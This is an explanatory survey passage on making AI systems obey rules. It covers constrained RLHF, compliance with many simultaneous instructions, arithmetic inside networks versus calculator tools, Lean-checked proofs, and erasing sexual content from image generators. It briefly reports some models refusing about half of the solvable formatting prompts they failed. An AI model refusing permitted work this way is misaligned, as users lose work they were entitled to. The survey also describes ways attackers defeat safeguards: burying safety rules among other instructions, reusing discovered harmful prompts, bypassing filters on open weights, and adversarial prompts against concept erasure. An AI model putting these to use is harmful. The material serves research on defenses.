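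Applying the limit to the average reply instead of every reply weakens the rule considerably. Suppose nine replies have a cost of −2 and the tenth has a cost of 8. The average is −1, so with d = 0 the model meets the limit even though one reply in ten is harmful. Nandwani and colleagues prevent this kind of offsetting in their own method by counting every negative value as zero before adding up. The total here would be 8, which exceeds their limit of zero. Their limit therefore requires compliance on every training example, but not on other inputs.

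The experiments started from Alpaca-7B, a small open model, and trained it in three rounds. From the second round on, researchers attacked the model and added the successful prompts to the training set. According to the crowdworkers, the share of harmful replies on the evaluation prompts fell from 53.08 to 2.45 percent, while helpfulness improved. The team also tried seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100 in place of the multiplier. The extreme weights sacrificed helpfulness or harmlessness, and GPT-4 judged even the moderate ones worse than the multiplier.

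This is a large improvement, but about one reply in 41 was still harmful. The cost model also makes mistakes. It classified 85 to 96 percent of test replies correctly, depending on the round, and the crowdworkers agreed with one another on safety only 67 percent of the time. Meeting the limit on average cost is therefore weak evidence that any particular reply is safe.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) argues that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee that the trained model meets even the average limit, and proposes a training method that meets a limit with high confidence. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) also describes RAD, which constrains the distribution of costs instead of only the mean. The paper's own method balances reward against cost while the model writes, without changing the model's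 weights, so it lacks the main practical advantage of training. All these methods depend on a learned cost model.

### Following many rules at once

Real instructions rarely contain only one rule. In the August preprint *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) measured how compliance changes as the number of rules grows. She built 4,527 prompts, each with 1 to 12 rules drawn from 36 types, and gave them to 15 models from eight families. In one sample prompt, the model must write an essay on renewable energy that has exactly three paragraphs, never uses the letter e, contains the words "solar", "carbon" and "wind", and has no word longer than eight letters. Programs, rather than another language model, checked compliance with every rule.

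The models obeyed a single rule about 71 percent of the time. For k rules, the average share of individual rules they obeyed closely followed

72 percent × 0.922^(k − 1)

At eight rules this is still about 41 percent, but the models satisfied all eight in only 5.7 percent of the prompts. The table shows how the models differ, with results averaged over all prompts that have a solution. The last column gives the number of rules at which the rate of complete success first drops below one half.

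| Model | Individual rules obeyed | Prompts with every rule obeyed | Rules at which success drops below half |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 79.8% | 64.2% | 7 |
| Claude 4.7 Opus | 67.0% | 49.6% | 6 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 55.6% | 31.6% | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 46.4% | 12.4% | 2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 15.5% | 7.2% | 1 |

Vasileva found that failures on different rules were nearly independent, so choosing compatible rules does not stop the chance of satisfying all of them from falling as rules are added. Rules fail together mainly when they depend on the same feature. For example, a text with the wrong number of sentences breaks every rule that refers to that number. If failures are independent, a model must obey each rule about 99 percent of the time to satisfy all ten rules 90 percent of the time.

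Compliance with rules about structure and order fell about twice as fast as compliance with rules about vocabulary. Models almost always produced the right number of paragraphs when that was the only rule, but did so only 40 percent of the time across all prompts. For avoiding a given word, the rate fell only from 98 to 90 percent. Vasileva's explanation is that rules about structure and order require the model to keep track of something throughout the text, while it can follow rules about vocabulary with a single decision.

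Asking the models to plan first did not help. Letting them correct their answers, or giving them five attempts, raised the threshold by only one or two rules. The gain from five attempts was about two-fifths of what independent attempts would have produced, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes. The remaining option is to make the model follow each rule more reliably, which training is meant to do.

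Another 444 prompts contained rules that could not all be satisfied, and the models were consistent about which rule they broke. One type forbids the letter e and requires the word "telephone". The models included the required words in 73 to 100 percent of these cases and avoided the forbidden letter in at most 7 percent. This preference held when the prompt contained up to six other rules. But when one rule banned digits and another required numbers, the models followed the ban in 84 to 91 percent of cases. When many rules competed, the models mostly broke the ones that require exact counting, such as a fixed number of words.

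Vasileva warns that an attacker could bury a safety rule under many other instructions. This is plausible, but her tests included no safety rules, and some of the direct contradictions rest on only three prompts. The absolute scores are also uncertain. Some models ran out of space while reasoning, and giving DeepSeek V4 Pro more space was enough to raise its threshold from three rules to five. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro refused to answer about half of the solvable prompts they failed. An audit found faults in the checking programs, and she fixed most but not all of them. The finding that small failure rates compound is more certain than any model's exact score, because it follows from arithmetic when failures are close to independent.

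### Averages and unforeseen cases

The main objection to relying on training is that it controls the average rate of violations over the training prompts. A model that always breaks a rule on 10 of 1,000 prompts, and never on the others, meets a limit of 1 percent. Ordinary users may rarely send those ten prompts, but an attacker who discovers one can send it repeatedly. Requiring zero violations on every training prompt removes the ten failures but doesn't cover prompts outside the training set. A monotone network, by contrast, enforces the rule through the signs of its weights, so the rule holds even for salaries that appear in no dataset.

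One argument for training is that a written rule covers only the cases its author thought of, while a model trained on many human judgements may recognise a harmful request even when its wording is new. The Safe RLHF results give this some support, since the evaluation used prompts that were not in the training data. But those prompts covered the same 14 categories of harm, and some came from the same rounds of attacks, so they only weakly test how the model handles unforeseen cases.

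Results are less encouraging for training on rules with exact checkers. IFBench, a benchmark Vasileva cites, showed that models had overfitted to the 25 rule types of an older, widely used test and were worse at following new ones. The IFBench paper proposes a training method meant to generalise better, so too little variety in training may be part of the problem. How well broad training carries over to a new kind of rule or attack therefore has to be measured each time.

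Training is more useful when combined with a check on the output. In the earlier example of repeated sampling, 91 percent of the pictures that passed the classifier were forbidden, because the hostile prompt almost always produced a forbidden picture. If training reduced this so that the prompt produced a forbidden picture only half the time, about 1 percent of the pictures that passed would be forbidden. This benefit depends on training working for that particular hostile prompt, and an average over the training data gives the least assurance for such prompts.

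## Arithmetic: learned in the network or computed outside it

The limits of training are easier to measure in arithmetic than in questions of harm, because an exact checker can check every answer. If a model writes that 47 boxes of 86 screws contain 4,024 screws in total, a calculator can show the mistake without a vote by crowdworkers. No known training method makes a general language model get every product right.

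Some researchers want the network itself to learn to calculate. A model often needs a number in the middle of other reasoning, and running another program takes time and requires software that may not be available. Multiplication is also a simple test of whether networks can learn a procedure at all. Other researchers think a language model should write down the calculation and let a program solve it. Programs can multiply numbers of any length exactly, so the network doesn't need to learn how to carry digits.

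### Multiplying column by column

School multiplication shows what a network would have to learn. Number the columns from the right, starting at 0, and call the digits of the two factors a₀, a₁, … and b₀, b₁, …. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, write the procedure in a form equivalent to this:

total of column k = (sum of aᵢ × bⱼ over all pairs with i + j = k) + carry from column k − 1

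digit k = last digit of the total

carry from column k = total / 10, rounded down

For 47 × 86, the steps are:

| Column | Products of digits | Carry in | Total | Digit | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (units) | 7 × 6 = 42 | 0 | 42 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 (tens) | 7 × 8 + 4 × 6 = 80 | 4 | 84 | 4 | 8 |
| 2 (hundreds) | 4 × 8 = 32 | 8 | 40 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 (thousands) | none | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

From bottom to top, the digits give 4042.

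In 47 × 86 = 4,042, the hundreds column contains only the product of 4 and 8, but its digit also depends on the 7 and the 6 through the carries. Replacing 47 with 48 raises the carry into the hundreds from 8 to 9 and gives 4,128. Replacing it with 46 lowers the carry to 7 and the hundreds total to 39, which gives 3,956, so changing the last digit of a factor can change the first digit of the answer. A model that writes numbers from left to right therefore has to work out all the carries before it writes the first digit.

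When longer numbers are multiplied, the middle digits of the answer depend on more products of digits. For two four-digit numbers, the thousands digit depends on four products in its own column and on a carry determined by six more. A designer can make a network monotone by fixing the signs of its weights, but no such simple condition on the weights makes a network carry correctly.

### Why ordinary training misses the middle digits

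Bai and colleagues trained small networks on 80,800 products of four-digit numbers and compared them. The networks were transformers, the design behind nearly all language models, in which components called attention heads move information from one position in the text to another. The two main networks had two layers with four heads each. They wrote the answer starting with the units digit, so each carry was available for the next column.

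One network was trained only on problems and answers, as in standard fine-tuning. It got about 81 percent of the digits right but only about 1 percent of the products. A network with twelve layers did no better. Much larger models can do better but still make errors. Bai and colleagues cite a fine-tuned model with 2 billion parameters that got 95 percent of products right.

The other network learned by implicit chain of thought. A chain of thought is a series of intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer. At first, the training text for 12 × 34 included the steps 48 + 360 and the running sum 408 between the problem and the answer. After each pass through the data, the training program deleted eight more tokens from the beginning of the steps, until only problems and answers remained. The network had to learn to compute the deleted steps internally. It got all 1,000 test products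 right.

To find out what differed, the researchers changed one digit of a factor at a time and measured how much the scores for each output digit moved. In the successful network, the middle digits of the answer responded to the distant digits that affect them. In the failed network, many of these dependencies were missing. They also tried to read the column totals (42, 84, 40 and 4 for 47 × 86) from the numbers inside each network, which worked much better in the successful one.

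The attention heads showed how the successful network obtains these totals. In the first layer, each head attends to one digit from each factor, and the network stores information about their product at the current position. When the network later writes a digit of the answer, heads in the second layer attend to the positions that hold the products for that column. For column 2, they retrieve a₂b₀, a₁b₁ and a₀b₂, along with the products that determine the carry.

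The failed network learned the two lowest digits and the highest one early, and the third-lowest later. It never learned the four in between, although training kept adjusting the weights to reduce the errors there. *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar order in a one-layer network that learned to multiply a five-digit number by a single digit. This network learned the lowest and highest digits of the answer fastest, because the lowest needs no carry and the highest is only a carry.

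Bai and colleagues add a second term to the training objective that trains two heads in the second layer to predict the column total at each step, penalising the squared error. With it, the two-layer network reached 99 percent without seeing any written steps. This supports their explanation, since supplying the missing totals was enough to make training work. But they had to know the algorithm and build part of it into the objective, and they acknowledge that the fix is specific to multiplication.

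*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) disputes that multiplication is hard to learn, attributing the distant connections between digits to writing them in a line. If the digits are laid out in a suitable grid, each step of long multiplication involves only neighbouring cells. With this layout, a network with 321 parameters multiplied every test example correctly, including numbers 683 times as long as those in training. The two accounts are compatible, since Bai and colleagues studied numbers written in a line. Chatbots also receive numbers that way, so the tiny network is closer to a purpose-built calculator than to a language model that has learned arithmetic.

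A perfect test score is weaker evidence than a proof. If a model correctly multiplies 1,000 random pairs of four-digit numbers, its error rate could still be as high as 0.3 percent, at 95 percent confidence. At that rate, it would get 243,000 of the 81 million ordered pairs wrong.

### What wrong products look like

The arithmetic mistakes small language models make are far from random. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) gave 16,991 multiplication problems to five models with up to about 3 billion parameters. The models had to complete prompts such as "47 × 86 =" without intermediate steps. The problems included every pair of two-digit numbers and went up to three-digit numbers times four-digit numbers. Overall accuracy ranged from 25 to 61 percent.

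Alibaba's Qwen3.5-2B wrote 3,542 wrong digits in the tens column. In 92.7 percent of these cases, the wrong and correct digits were both even or both odd, compared with about 44 percent expected by chance. If the correct answer were 4,042, for example, a mistake in the tens digit would be more likely to produce 4,062 than 4,052. In the two highest columns, 64 and 85 percent of the wrong digits were off by exactly one, as if the model had made a carrying error.

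Bolton and colleagues conclude that the model tracks whether a digit is even or odd more reliably than it tracks the digit itself. The successful network in Bai and colleagues' experiment suggests a possible explanation. It represented the ten digits as the corners of a prism, with the even digits on one pentagon and the odd digits on the other, so a small disturbance could move it to another digit on the same pentagon. But nobody has tested this explanation in Qwen3.5-2B. The even-odd pattern was weaker in two other Qwen models and absent in models from Google and Meta, which may have got too many products wrong for it to appear.

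Qwen3.5-2B's wrong answers differed from the correct product by 1.1 percent on average. For 47 × 86 = 4,042, that is an error of about 44, which a reader who checks the figure by estimating 50 × 86 = 4,300 would not notice. Such errors are harmless in a rough estimate, but they break the rule that every stated product must be correct.

### Writing out the steps

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited amount of computation per token. A scratchpad, a written record of intermediate results, lets the model spread a calculation over many tokens and refer to its earlier results. These steps stay in the output, unlike those in implicit chain of thought.

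Kasliwal (2026), in *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers*, trained networks with about 10.6 million parameters, not counting those for the vocabulary, to write out intermediate steps in a scratchpad. For 482 + 357, the network adds the hundreds, tens and units separately, then writes 839. After training on numbers of up to three digits, one network solved 510 of 514 new additions in that range. It solved none of the 486 additions with four-digit numbers, although they require the same procedure with one more column.

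Tokenization may explain part of this collapse. The networks' vocabulary has single tokens for many two- and three-digit numbers but splits four-digit numbers into irregular pieces. Kasliwal names this as a plausible cause and recommends testing networks that read one digit at a time. The experiment therefore leaves open whether scratchpads can work for longer numbers, but it shows that a network can be 99 percent accurate within the training range and still fail on numbers just outside it.

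Multiplication remained difficult even within the range. The best network solved 112 of 1,000 problems. For 983 × 43, one network split the factors into hundreds, tens and units and multiplied all six pairs correctly, getting 36,000, 2,700, 3,200, 240, 120 and 9. It then added these to get 43,992 instead of 42,269. Kasliwal suggests adding the terms two at a time, since the network could add two numbers reliably, but he did not test this.

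Larger models can fail at the same step. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) shows Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, multiplying 62 × 79. The model found the partial products 558 and 4,340 but added them to get 4,858 instead of 4,898. After further training with reinforcement learning, it solved this problem correctly.

More training can also undo what a network has learned. One of Kasliwal's networks solved 260 of 300 divisions by a single-digit number. During another 20,000 training steps, the training file restarted from the beginning, where it contained only addition and subtraction, and the network's score fell to 0 of 300. The usual protection is to mix old problems into the new ones, but Kasliwal did not try it. More training cannot make a network lose monotonicity if its weights are kept non-negative.

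In *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026) tried to improve two Qwen models, with 30 and 235 billion parameters, by training small add-on modules on worked examples. Each module learned one method: column multiplication, splitting a factor into parts, or rounding and correcting. In 432 comparisons per model, the modules corrected one wrong answer in the smaller model but made 113 right answers wrong. In the larger model, they corrected four and made 117 wrong. Training on about 1,000 artificial examples seems to have disturbed skills that the models already had. The method was probably not the cause, because modules that learned only the style of worked examples also did mostly harm.

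### What frontier models can multiply without tools

These small-model scores don't measure how well the leading commercial models multiply, and those models have improved quickly. Qiu and colleagues tested GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, on 100 multiplication problems of each length. It got 99 percent right for one-digit factors, 82 percent for two digits, 43 percent for three, 13 percent for four and 5 percent for five.

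How accurately newer models multiply depends heavily on whether they may reason before answering. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that most models solve more than 90 percent of three-digit products without written reasoning, but that even frontier models cannot solve five-digit products this way. In *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025), GPT-5 solved 97.8 percent of the multiplication problems with maximal reasoning and 14.2 percent with minimal reasoning. DeepSeek v3.1 solved 63.6 percent with maximal reasoning and 20.2 percent with none. These tests varied the amount of reasoning, but it is harder to rule out that a commercial model uses a tool. Bai and colleagues caution that some proprietary models that multiply well may do so with outside help.

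Balter and colleagues gave the same 10,000 problems to models as text, as images and, where possible, as speech. They measure difficulty by a number they name arithmetic load:

load = (digits in both factors) × (nonzero digits in both factors)

The load is 4 × 4 = 16 for 47 × 86, and 10 × 10 = 100 for two five-digit numbers without zeros. For each model, the researchers then fitted a curve that predicts accuracy from the load. The table gives the accuracy these curves imply for problems typed as numerals, with no zeros in either factor.

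| Digits in each factor | Load | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Grok 4.20 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 99.1% | 99.8% | 99.98% |
| 3 | 36 | 90% | 98% | 99.5% |
| 4 | 64 | 21% | 67% | 68% |
| 5 | 100 | 0.3% | 3% | 0.6% |

According to its curve, GPT-5.4 gets about one two-digit product in 5,000 wrong. If errors were independent, a document with 1,000 such products would have a nearly one in five chance of containing a mistake. The curves are approximate and least reliable at such extremes, so the table is better evidence for the steep drop between three and five digits than for any single value.

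Accuracy depended more on a problem's load than on its format. Gemini 2.5 Flash did almost equally well with text, images and speech. GPT-5.4 fell to 50 percent accuracy at a load of about 69 for typed numerals and about 61 for images of numbers written as words. For Grok 4.20, the gap was larger, with loads of 70 and 51. When Balter and colleagues asked the models only to identify the numbers, the models were right more than 99 percent of the time in every format, so most of the errors came from the calculation and not from misreading the problem.

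Gemini 3.1 Pro made no mistakes on problems with a load of up to 100. It took over an hour for each format, while the other models took minutes, and it wrote at least ten times as many tokens as they did. In an extended test, it began to make mistakes at a load of about 360, for example on 1632178320 × 5683473970.

This is a large advance on GPT-4, and it weakens any claim that language models cannot learn to multiply. A model that reasons at length can calculate ordinary products without making any errors on a test. All of these models already have successors, which may do better. But Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy still declines as numbers grow, and nobody has proved that it is always correct on numbers below the size where the decline begins.

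### Handing the calculation to a program

To compute outside the network, a model writes a request in a format that the surrounding software recognises. For example, when a sentence needs the total number of screws, the model writes the expression `47 * 86`. The software pauses the model and passes the expression to an interpreter, a program that executes code. The interpreter returns 4042, the software adds it to the text, and the model continues from there. For a longer task, the model can write a program with named quantities and several steps. Blocking tokens that break the grammar can ensure that the request is well formed.

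The interpreter uses the same procedure for ten digits as for two, and its accuracy does not depend on the network's training. It can compute the ten-digit product that Gemini 3.1 Pro had difficulty computing exactly and almost instantly. Bolton and colleagues note that commercial chatbots often use tools for larger calculations. A chatbot's correct answer to a long multiplication may therefore be no evidence of what its network can do.

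When a system runs code that a model has written, it has to wait for the interpreter, and developers have to isolate the code so that it can't do damage. Two research systems avoid these problems by connecting a calculator directly to the network.

OccamLLM, from 2024, adds a small trained component that uses the language model's internal state to select an operation for a calculator and the numbers from the text to apply it to. A trained switch then selects either the language model or the calculator to produce the next piece of output. The language model stays unchanged. Built on Meta's Llama 3, the system scored 100 percent in tests of single operations, including multiplication, division, logarithms and square roots. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model of the time, scored lower, with or without a code interpreter.

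The Integrated Gated Calculator (2025) puts the calculator inside the network. The module takes the numbers and the operation from the network's internal state, calculates the result on the same processor that runs the network, and feeds it back through a gate that can stay closed when a text needs no arithmetic. A Llama model with this module answered 98 to 99 percent of the problems correctly in every category of a standard arithmetic test. Because the calculator is exact, the remaining errors presumably arise in the learned parts that supply its inputs and use its result.

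### From the words to the right calculation

Both systems, like an ordinary interpreter, guarantee only that the result follows from the inputs. Consider a word problem: "A workshop buys 47 boxes of 86 screws. Three screws in each box are bent. How many straight screws does it have?" A model that overlooks the words "in each box" writes

`47 * 86 - 3`

and the interpreter returns 4039. The correct expression is

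`47 * (86 - 3)`

which gives 3901. The first answer is 138 screws too high, but the interpreter reports no error because the calculation is correct. A checker that recomputes every product in the final text would also pass it, since 47 × 86 really is 4,042.

Nobody can write an exact checker for this mistake, because it would have to compare the expression with the meaning of the story. A developer can have the model set up the problem several times and compare the expressions. This helps with accidental slips, but less when the model makes the same error in interpreting the sentence each time, as the models in Vasileva's tests tended to do.

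A model may fail to detect that a calculation is needed and write a total from memory instead of calling the interpreter. Software can watch for phrases of the form "47 × 86 =" and fill in the result automatically, which guarantees that every product in that form is correct. It would miss a product stated in words unless another program recognised the multiplication. If the problem arrives as a photograph or a recording, the model may also misread a digit, and the answer will then be wrong even though the calculator works correctly.

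An error can still occur at the last step, when the model reports the result of the calculation. Although the result, 4042, is already in its text, the model usually writes the sentence token by token, and softmax gives wrong digits some probability. Developers can prevent wrong digits by having the software insert the number and blocking any change to it, but the model could still write "4,042 boxes" instead of "4,042 screws".

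### Checking whole proofs

Proof checkers divide the work in the same way for mathematical arguments, with a model proposing a proof and a program checking it. In Lean, a programming language for this purpose, the user must state a theorem and its proof formally. A small core program then tests whether each step follows from the rules of logic and from results it has already accepted. Lean accepts a proof that 47 × 86 = 4042, and no valid proof exists that the product is 4024. It can also check a finite proof about all whole numbers, which covers infinitely many cases, as the proof of monotonicity does.

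Sampling proofs until Lean accepts one is rejection sampling with an exact checker, so even an unreliable model can produce reliable proofs this way. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) describes Axiom, a company that pairs proofs for human readers with Lean versions. Ken Ono, Axiom's founding mathematician, says its system has in some cases gone from an open research problem to a complete, machine-checked proof in roughly 24 hours.

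In August 2026, OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, with solutions to ten open problems. An internal version of its Astra model found the arguments and then translated each into Lean. A Lean user can write "sorry" in place of a missing step and continue as if it were proved. Quartz (2026) reported that none of the ten formal proofs contained a "sorry".

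The weak point is again the translation, because Lean checks the formal statement, which may differ from what its author meant. For example, subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero. If a user does not declare 47 and 86 to be integers, Lean treats them as natural numbers and accepts a proof that 47 − 86 = 0. The proof is valid under Lean's definition, but it would mislead anyone who expected −39. A similar mismatch is much harder to spot in research mathematics, where definitions can run to many pages. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* points out that mathematicians still have to assess a result's assumptions and significance after a formal check.

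OpenAI was less cautious on October 6, when it released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. They came from an evaluation with about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that only about 42 percent of the main results had a Lean version. OpenAI warned that results without one could contain errors.

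OpenAI withdrew three of 722 manuscripts within a day of releasing them, Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised fourteen others, in some cases to repair proofs. Lean catches this kind of sign error when a formal proof follows the written argument step by step. The number of withdrawals does not give the error rate, because most of the manuscripts had not yet had a thorough independent review.

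Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reported that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field, number theory. He considered seven of them relevant, and only one had a formal check. Alex Townsend of Cornell University argued that OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first. At the end of November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still put the formalised share at about 42 percent. It also quoted Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who expected most of the results to be correct or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

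A sound formal proof can fail to support the paper it accompanies. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid motion. Its model took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 hours to formalise and verify it, according to Mint. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge compared the Lean code with the paper and found that the code does not correspond to the paper's proof. Hansen thinks the code does represent a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, Lean has verified the one in the code, but mathematicians still have to check the one in the paper.

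## Removing sexual content from what an image model can draw

A developer can use a calculator for arithmetic, but no program can decide exactly whether a picture is sexualised. A filter built on a classifier can block many such pictures, as long as it runs. Many image generators are open-weight models, meaning the developer publishes the network's weights. Anyone can then run a copy and decide whether to run a filter with it. In *Empty Space*, Novello and Tonello (2026) point out that people with access to the weights can bypass both filters on finished pictures and methods that steer the network while it draws.

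The main argument for removing a model's ability to draw sexual content is that users then can't get it by switching off a filter. Developers can remove the ability by leaving sexual images out of the training data or by changing the model after training.

### Filtering the training data

Image generators learn from hundreds of millions or billions of captioned pictures, too many for people to inspect. Developers therefore run a classifier that estimates how likely each picture is to be sexual, and discard those that score above a threshold.

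Suppose a collection has a billion pictures, 30 million of them sexual. A classifier that catches 99 percent of these leaves 300,000 in the training data. If it also wrongly discards 2 percent of the rest, the developer loses 19.4 million harmless pictures. Most of these would probably show a lot of bare skin, such as beach scenes and medical photographs, so the model would train on fewer examples of the human body. Lowering the classifier's threshold removes more sexual pictures but also more harmless ones.

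Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2 in November 2022, after using a strict classifier to remove adult content from the training pictures. Users complained that the new version drew people badly. The company acknowledged that the filter had also removed many ordinary pictures of people, and loosened it for version 2.1 about two weeks later. *EraseAnything++* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the filtering as costly and says it significantly affected the model's performance.

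Child-protection groups ask for a narrower rule. In its 2024 principles, Thorn asks developers to keep pictures of children separate from adult sexual content in training data. Removing known abuse images is not enough, because generators can create new ones by combining things they learned from separate pictures. A developer who removes all adult sexual content can keep ordinary pictures of children, so the model can still draw a school class or a family dinner.

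Filtering covers only the training that the developer controls. Anyone who has the weights can train the model further on the kind of pictures the developer removed. Good filtering should still make this harder than starting from an unfiltered model, because the filtered model has to learn the content rather than regain access to it. But the model has already learned about bodies, skin and poses from permitted pictures, so it has less to learn.

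### Training a model away from its own prediction

Data has to be filtered before training, and Novello and Tonello note that retraining a large model on cleaned data is extremely expensive. Most research is therefore on concept erasure, which changes a trained image model so that it no longer depicts a chosen concept.

ESD, an influential method from 2023, uses the model's own predictions for this. The developer keeps one copy of the model frozen and trains another. Both receive the same noisy picture. The frozen copy makes one prediction for a prompt that names the concept and one for an empty prompt, and the difference between them is what the concept contributes. The copy in training learns to predict the opposite contribution:

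target = p(empty) − η × (p(concept) − p(empty))

Here p is the frozen copy's prediction, and η controls how far the target moves away from the concept. In the original method, p is an estimate of the noise. Fan and colleagues adapted the formula to FLUX.1 [dev], an open model with 12 billion parameters that predicts the direction the noisy picture should move. They set η to 2.

If one number in the frozen copy's prediction is 0.2 for the empty prompt and 0.5 for "naked person", the concept contributes 0.3, so the target is 0.2 − 2 × 0.3 = −0.4. Training adjusts the second copy until it predicts about −0.4 for "naked person". Nobody has to collect or label any pictures. The formula only sets targets for the prompts used in training. The effect on other wordings and on harmless prompts depends on how the change spreads through the network.

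### Rewriting how words affect the picture

Closed-form methods change the weights with a single calculation instead of many training steps. They rely on how models such as Stable Diffusion 1.5 process a prompt. A text encoder turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. The denoising network, which draws the image, receives the embeddings through its cross-attention layers. In these layers, one matrix turns each embedding into a key, which determines which parts of the picture respond to the token, and another turns it into a value, which determines what the token contributes to those parts.

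Novello and Tonello describe Unified Concept Editing (UCE), which replaces an original matrix W₀ by the matrix W that minimises

Σ‖Wc − W₀c*‖² + λ₁ Σ‖Wk − W₀k‖² + λ₂‖W − W₀‖²

The first sum runs over the concepts to erase, where c is the concept's embedding and c* is the embedding of a harmless substitute. The second runs over the concepts to keep, with embeddings k. The last term penalizes any change to the matrix. Since every term is a squared linear expression, one formula gives the minimum.

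In a simplified example, each embedding has two numbers, the first for a person and the second for bare skin. "Naked person" is (1, 1), "person" is (1, 0) and "bare foot" is (0, 1). If one row of W₀ is (2, 4), the three concepts produce 6, 2 and 4. The developer wants "naked person" to produce the same output as "person", and lists only "person" as a concept to keep.

If λ₂ is close to zero, the solution is nearly (2, 0), so "naked person" and "person" both produce about 2, as intended. But "bare foot" falls from 4 to about 0, although the developer didn't ask to erase it. With λ₁ = λ₂ = 1, the solution is (1.2, 2.4), so "bare foot" produces 2.4, but "naked person" produces 3.6 instead of 2, and "person" drops to 1.2. Erasing one concept affects others whose embeddings overlap with it, unless the developer has listed them as concepts to preserve or accepts weaker erasure.

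Closed-form methods work less well on larger models. Stable Diffusion XL has 340 million numbers in its key and value matrices, compared with 19 million for Stable Diffusion 1.5. Novello and Tonello suspect that the larger matrices spread each concept widely, while the λ₂ term divides the correction into many tiny changes. Their method, SPACE, adds a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, which sets 80 to 90 percent of them to zero.

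After SPACE erased Van Gogh's style, a classifier still recognised it in 72 percent of the pictures, compared with 86 percent after UCE. The stronger erasure also affected other painters' styles. The classifier had recognised Picasso's style in every picture from the original model, but in only 58 percent after SPACE.

### Making forbidden prompts indistinguishable from harmless ones

*TEA* (Farashah, Shi and colleagues, 2026) retrains only the text encoder and leaves the drawing network unchanged. A language model wrote 50 prompts that describe nudity and five harmless versions of each, which gave 250 pairs. A typical pair describes a woman in a garden, topless in one prompt and wearing a summer dress in the other.

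Training alternates between two networks. A small discriminator learns to predict from each token's embedding whether the prompt is forbidden or harmless. The text encoder then learns to produce embeddings of forbidden prompts that the discriminator classifies as harmless. A second term in the encoder's objective keeps the embeddings of harmless prompts close to their original values. Training takes about five seconds on one processor. The team measured about two seconds for UCE, 0.7 hours for ESD, and about 15 hours for AdvUnlearn, which trains against adversarial prompts.

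Farashah and colleagues justify the design with a bound:

risk(forbidden prompts) ≤ risk(harmless prompts) + d/2

The risk is the probability that a random prompt of a given kind produces a picture showing nudity. The number d measures how well classifiers in a chosen family can separate forbidden prompts from harmless ones by their embeddings. Half of d is the largest difference, for any classifier in the family, between the share of forbidden prompts it flags and the share of harmless prompts it flags. If the best classifier flags 30 percent of forbidden prompts and 25 percent of harmless ones, d/2 is 0.05. If harmless prompts lead to nudity 0.1 percent of the time, forbidden prompts can then do so at most 5.1 percent of the time.

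The proof builds classifiers from the drawing network. Let h(z) be the probability that the network draws nudity when it receives the embedding z. For any threshold t, checking whether h(z) is above t is a yes-or-no test, so the shares of forbidden and harmless prompts that pass it differ by at most d/2. For either group of prompts, the average of h equals the share with h(z) above t, averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1. The two risks are these averages for forbidden and harmless prompts, so they also differ by at most d/2.

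The bound assumes a perfect concept indicator, a function that correctly identifies whether any picture shows the concept. Nobody has such a function for nudity, so developers can only estimate the risks with a fallible detector. The family of classifiers must also include every test based on h, which depends on the entire drawing network. The discriminator used in training has only two layers and may miss differences that affect the drawing network's output. After training, simple linear classifiers were worse at separating the two kinds of prompts, but this doesn't show that d is small. The bound also limits only an average over random prompts, so an attacker may still find individual prompts that produce the concept.

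How well TEA resists attackers therefore has to be tested. Farashah and colleagues measured the attack success rate, the share of adversarial requests that still produce the forbidden content, on three collections of prompts. The average fell from 92.58 to 1.14 percent for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and from 42.79 to 7.49 percent for the newer Stable Diffusion 3.5. They also inserted the encoders trained for Stable Diffusion 3.5 into FLUX.1 [dev] without further training, which lowered the rate from 66.24 to 24.51 percent, although a second nudity detector gave much lower figures for the same FLUX pictures.

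The effect on ordinary pictures was modest. The CLIP score, which measures how well a picture matches its caption, fell from 31.45 to 30.72 for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and from 32.25 to 31.13 for Stable Diffusion 3.5.

### Newer models and a different target

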